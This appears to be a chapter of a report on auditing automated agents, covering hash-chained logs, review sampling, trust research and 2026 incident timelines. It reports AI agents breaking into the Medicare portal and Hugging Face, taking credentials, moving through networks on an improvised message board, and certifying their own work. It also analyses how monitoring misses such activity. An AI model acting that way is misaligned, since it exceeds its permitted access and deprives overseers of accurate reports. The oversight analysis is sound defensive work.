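Several of the schemes described earlier call for logs that reveal tampering. Such logs are often built as hash chains. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find a second text that matches a given fingerprint.

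The hospital's log could work like this:

1. The software disconnects the desktop. The log stores this as entry e₁ and computes its fingerprint, h₁.
2. An analyst releases the desktop. The log stores this as e₂ and computes h₂ from e₂ and h₁ together.
3. The log treats every later entry in the same way, so that each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it.
4. Once an hour, the log sends its latest fingerprint to an outside auditor, who keeps a copy.
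5. To check the log, the auditor recomputes the fingerprints from the first entry onwards and compares the results with the stored copies.

In symbols, with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of text,

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Suppose a manager later edits e₂ so that the desktop seems to have been offline for ten minutes instead of four hours. That changes h₂, which changes h₃, and so on through the final fingerprint. The final fingerprint no longer matches the copy the auditor holds, so the auditor knows that someone has altered the log.

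Without the outside copy, a manager who controlled the log could edit e₂, recompute every later fingerprint, and leave a chain that looked consistent. Even with hourly copies, the manager could rewrite any entries added since the last copy.

The chain shows only that nobody changed the entries after the auditor received the fingerprint, not that they were true or complete to begin with. If the software disconnects four desktops overnight and logs three, the chain will preserve the incomplete log. To find the missing disconnection, the auditor has to compare the log with another source, such as network equipment that shows all four desktops dropping off.

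### The agent's account and the affected system's log

An agent's own account is weak evidence of what it did, because the same fault or attack that caused a bad action can also distort the report of it. Dykstra describes a coding agent that writes a patch, writes the tests, summarises the results and certifies that they are good enough, which he calls a polished form of self-attestation. He proposes keeping the evidence separate from the workflow that produced the action, for example by running tests the agent did not write.

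The log of the system that an agent acted on is better evidence than the agent's own account, provided that the agent can't edit that log. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recommends treating the system's log as evidence and the agent's account as a claim.

An edit log can reveal automated activity that a company has not disclosed. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI did not disclose this publicly, but outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the episode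 the day after the researchers published their report.

OpenAI had more control over the outside review of its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the review's terms and limited it to roughly the week of the breach. The review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. When a company decides what reviewers examine, their findings can be accurate and still leave readers with too good an opinion of the company.

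The affected system's log shows what reached the system, but seldom why. An intruder who can run commands on a server may also be able to change the logs stored there, so the server should send a copy of each entry elsewhere as it writes it. Problems recorded in a log will go unnoticed unless a person or a program reads it.

### A 2 per cent sample

Many organisations have people read a sample of the record. Suppose reviewers at the company with 10,000 daily actions read a random 2 per cent, and five of the day's actions were harmful. The chance that at least one of the five is in the sample is

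$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$$

or about 10 per cent. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions they read, it falls to about 5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, they would need to read about 45 per cent of the record, or 4,500 actions a day.

Choosing what to read helps far more than reading a little more. Suppose a program ranks the actions by how suspicious they look, reviewers read the top 2 per cent, and each harmful action has a 60 per cent chance of ranking that high. The reviewers do the same amount of work, but the chance that they see at least one is now

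$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99$$

This calculation assumes that the program misses each action independently. If the five are alike, it may catch all or none of them, and the chance of catching any is then only 60 per cent. If they belong to a type of misbehaviour its designers never considered, the chance could be close to zero. An organisation therefore also needs some random sampling, mainly to find out what its ranking misses.

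Neither method covers activity that nobody monitors. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It had not applied that monitoring to every workload in which a model used tools. A reviewer could have read all the monitoring records and still missed an incident in a workload they didn't cover.

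### The Medicare portal breach

One incident that OpenAI discovered late involved the Australian government. In June 2026, the company was testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and OpenAI intended it to use published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

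The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website about the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia runs both the scheme and the site. Without an account or password, the agent ran commands on the server by sending them through the public reporting page. It retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

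Documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November give most of the later dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
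| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York the following week. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

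On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the breach. For up to 55 days, OpenAI had a record of the breach but had not noticed the breach itself. For at least another 29 days, its security team knew and was still investigating. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, but the second depended on when the company thought it knew enough to tell anyone.

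Services Australia's logs did not trigger an alarm in June, so they did not help detect the breach. They became useful in September, when the agency checked them to see whether the agent had done anything that OpenAI's email left out.

Such a check is possible only if the logs still exist. Mitiga's executive warns in TechRadar that organisations typically keep these logs for 90 days. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability 88 days after the breach and was still reviewing logs three days later, on 18 September. An agency with 90-day retention would by then have lost the entries it most needed, those from the day of the breach.

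The check was worth making because OpenAI's account changed. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September gave the same assurance. Ten days later, OpenAI said in a statement that the model had retrieved credentials. This matters because stolen credentials can let an intruder return. The earlier assurances meant only that nobody had found the evidence yet. It is unclear whether the agency's logs or OpenAI's own review led to the correction.

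Officials also gave reassurances too early about other websites. When the government announced the breach, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said interactions with three more sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that it was unclear how much of the system's information should have been accessible.

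### Other delays in 2026

Other AI developers took about as long. Two of the figures below come from TechRadar's opinion piece, and the last comes from Kwon's evidence to the inquiry, as reported in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The figures measure different things, so they do not show which company was slowest.

| Incident | What the interval measures | Length |
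|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Breach to notice | 84 days |
| A false tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police | Action to detection | 72 days |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | Breach to confirmation | About four months |
| OpenAI and a later New South Wales case | Notice to the state government | Within 48 hours |

Kwon attributed the faster notice in New South Wales to live monitoring, which now triggers an alarm when a model in training uses the internet improperly. A single self-reported case is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. OpenAI had also decided to notify people before it fully understood an incident, so it could skip the weeks it had previously spent establishing the facts.

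An alert does not help if the person who reads it lets the activity continue. On 27 June, about two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Another internal team had seen an agent use the board a month earlier. The hospital could reduce this risk by choosing in advance which alerts stop the software, so that a tired analyst doesn't have to decide in the middle of the night.

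Searching old records is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents. A month at that rate would cost at least US$15 million, far more than a hospital could pay. A hospital would do better to decide what it needs to log and check the log while it is still small.

A search that finds nothing is only as reassuring as the search was thorough. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Suppose an outsider had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that such a case existed. If the review had a 50 per cent chance of finding it, the outsider should now put the chance at

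$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 per cent. If the review would have found it 95 times in 100, the figure drops to about 1 per cent. The number of transcripts alone doesn't tell the outsider which figure to use. Anthropic could supply the missing number by planting known cases and reporting how many its review found.

### What explanations do to trust

Explanations can raise trust in an automated system even when the system has not earned it. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. They expected the aid to be reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, the students trusted and relied on it more, even where the aid did not deserve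 it. If records and explanations improved people's judgement, they would raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones.

After each mistaken disconnection, the hospital's analysts might read a note that backup programs can look like ransomware. This is true, and it could keep them from giving up on a good detector, but it would be true whatever the detector's quality and might also make them more patient with a poor one.

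Bansal and colleagues found a similar problem in more recent experiments with AI advice, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). They gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not these were correct, and did not improve people's performance beyond what the advice alone had achieved.

Whether this does harm depends on the stakes. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance by ten percentage points for good and bad advice alike, and that 80 of every 100 recommendations are right. People then accept eight more good recommendations and two more bad ones. If accepting a good one gains g and accepting a bad one loses ℓ, the explanation is worth having when

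$$8g > 2\ell \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ell < 4g$$

Someone choosing a film can easily accept those terms. In a critical system, a bad recommendation may do hundreds of times more harm than a good one does good, and in that case the same explanation would make things worse.

Explanations can also reduce overreliance if they make the advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that people solving mazes relied less on wrong answers when the explanation saved them enough effort in checking. A link to the backup vendor's signature on the suspicious program would help an analyst in this way, because she can look at the signature in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the program seemed malicious would add to her reading without giving her any evidence to check.

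These experiments used students and online volunteers. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) tested more realistic conditions in *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle*, with licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. Displays that made the automation's activity easier to see improved performance in some designs but not all, so an organization would need to test a particular display with its own crews. Better performance also would not show that the crews' trust was better calibrated.

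Telling people that a system has been audited gives them even less to check than an explanation does. If Power is right that people expect too much of audits, an "audited" label would probably raise trust regardless of what the audit covered. Researchers could test this by showing staff two systems, one sound and one faulty, and telling half the staff that auditors had examined both. If the label raised trust equally in both systems, it would have made staff more confident without helping them tell the sound system from the faulty one.

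### Trust after a published failure

If O'Neill is right that people place trust well when they can check a claim, an honest account of a failure might restore some trust. The Medicare case offers only a little evidence for this. Albanese was harshly critical when he announced the breach, but after the apology he called OpenAI very constructive and open, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*. He is one politician, though, and his government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The newspaper also cites an August survey in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, but the public didn't yet know about the breach, so the survey can't show how the disclosure changed opinion.

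CrowdStrike's high customer retention after its July 2024 outage doesn't prove that openness works, though it is sometimes cited as proof. The company published detailed reports on the outage and, in the following quarter, reported gross retention of about 97 per cent, meaning that it kept that share of its existing subscription revenue, before counting new sales. Customers went on relying on CrowdStrike, but not necessarily because they trusted it. Many had contracts still to run, replacing security software on thousands of computers is slow and risky, and CrowdStrike had offered customers extra products and flexible terms after the outage. Some may have stayed because the reports convinced them, but the retention rate can't show how many.

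Counts of published failures can also mislead people who compare companies. Suppose one company has ten incidents and finds and reports eight, while another has 20 and finds and reports four. A reader who counts reports will trust the second company more, even though it had twice as many incidents. The gap between real and reported incidents may be large. Mitiga's executive counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates from his own tally that the true number exceeds 80.

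OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. A legal duty could have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to send its email after documenting the breach. It would have done little about the preceding 55 days, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't found. A duty that penalized companies for each report but not for failing to look could discourage them from searching. Reports would be easier to compare if companies also stated how much activity they had reviewed and what share of planted incidents they had caught.

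### What each reviewer needs to know

Dykstra, a security researcher at RTX BBN Technologies, starts from the premise that nobody fully understands a large software system. He therefore asks how an organisation can make its partial understanding accountable, and gives six necessary conditions:

- the organisation states what its understanding covers and what it assumes;
- people can inspect the evidence independently of the agent that made the claim;
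- a named person or role is responsible for accepting the evidence and the remaining uncertainty;
- the record says what is still unknown;
- the people who receive the information can act on it;
- the organisation updates its conclusions when the system changes.

No single report can meet these conditions for everyone, because people in different roles make different decisions. Dykstra lists what each role needs to understand, and his list fits the hospital as follows:

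| Role | What that person needs to know at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Developer | What changed in the detection rule, and which tests support the change |
| Operator | Which machines are offline now, whether the software is within its limits, and how to release a machine |
| Incident responder | What happened in what order, and what can still be done |
| Auditor or regulator | What the hospital claims, what supports the claim, and who accepted the remaining doubt |
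| Nurse or patient | What the software did to them, and whom to ask about it |
| Executive | Which unknowns the hospital is accepting, and which risks it can't pass on to the vendor |

Giving everyone the complete log would not meet these needs. Dykstra warns that giving the wrong person too much information at the wrong time adds to the workload without improving security.

He also suggests two tests. The first, evidence linkage, checks whether an auditor can trace each claim behind an action to evidence, stated assumptions and a responsible person. The second, invalidation latency, measures how long the organisation takes to recognise that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. An auditor at the hospital could change a setting in the backup tool without telling anyone, then time how long it takes someone to notice that last year's approval assumed the old setting. A hash chain would not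 detect this problem, because every old entry would still be intact.

The Medicare case suggests why it helps to record what is unknown. OpenAI held back its notice while it validated the facts. In mid-August, it could have reported that a model had run commands on the server, that it had found no sign of access to patient records, and that it did not yet know whether the model had taken credentials. Services Australia could then have closed the vulnerability about four weeks sooner and started checking its own logs while they were fresher. Kwon similarly said at the hearing that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

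Dykstra illustrates his proposal with examples but reports no trial of it in a working organisation. He sets no pass mark for either test and accepts that a list of unknowns will be incomplete. The scheme could also turn into the kind of form-filling that O'Neill describes, with staff copying last month's unknowns into this month's report. Timing the response to a hidden change offers some protection, because staff can't pass that test by completing a form. A hospital could try it on one detection rule and compare the results with those of its existing audit. If the existing audit gave the rule a clean report while the hidden change went unnoticed for weeks, the regulator would have good reason to trust that audit less.
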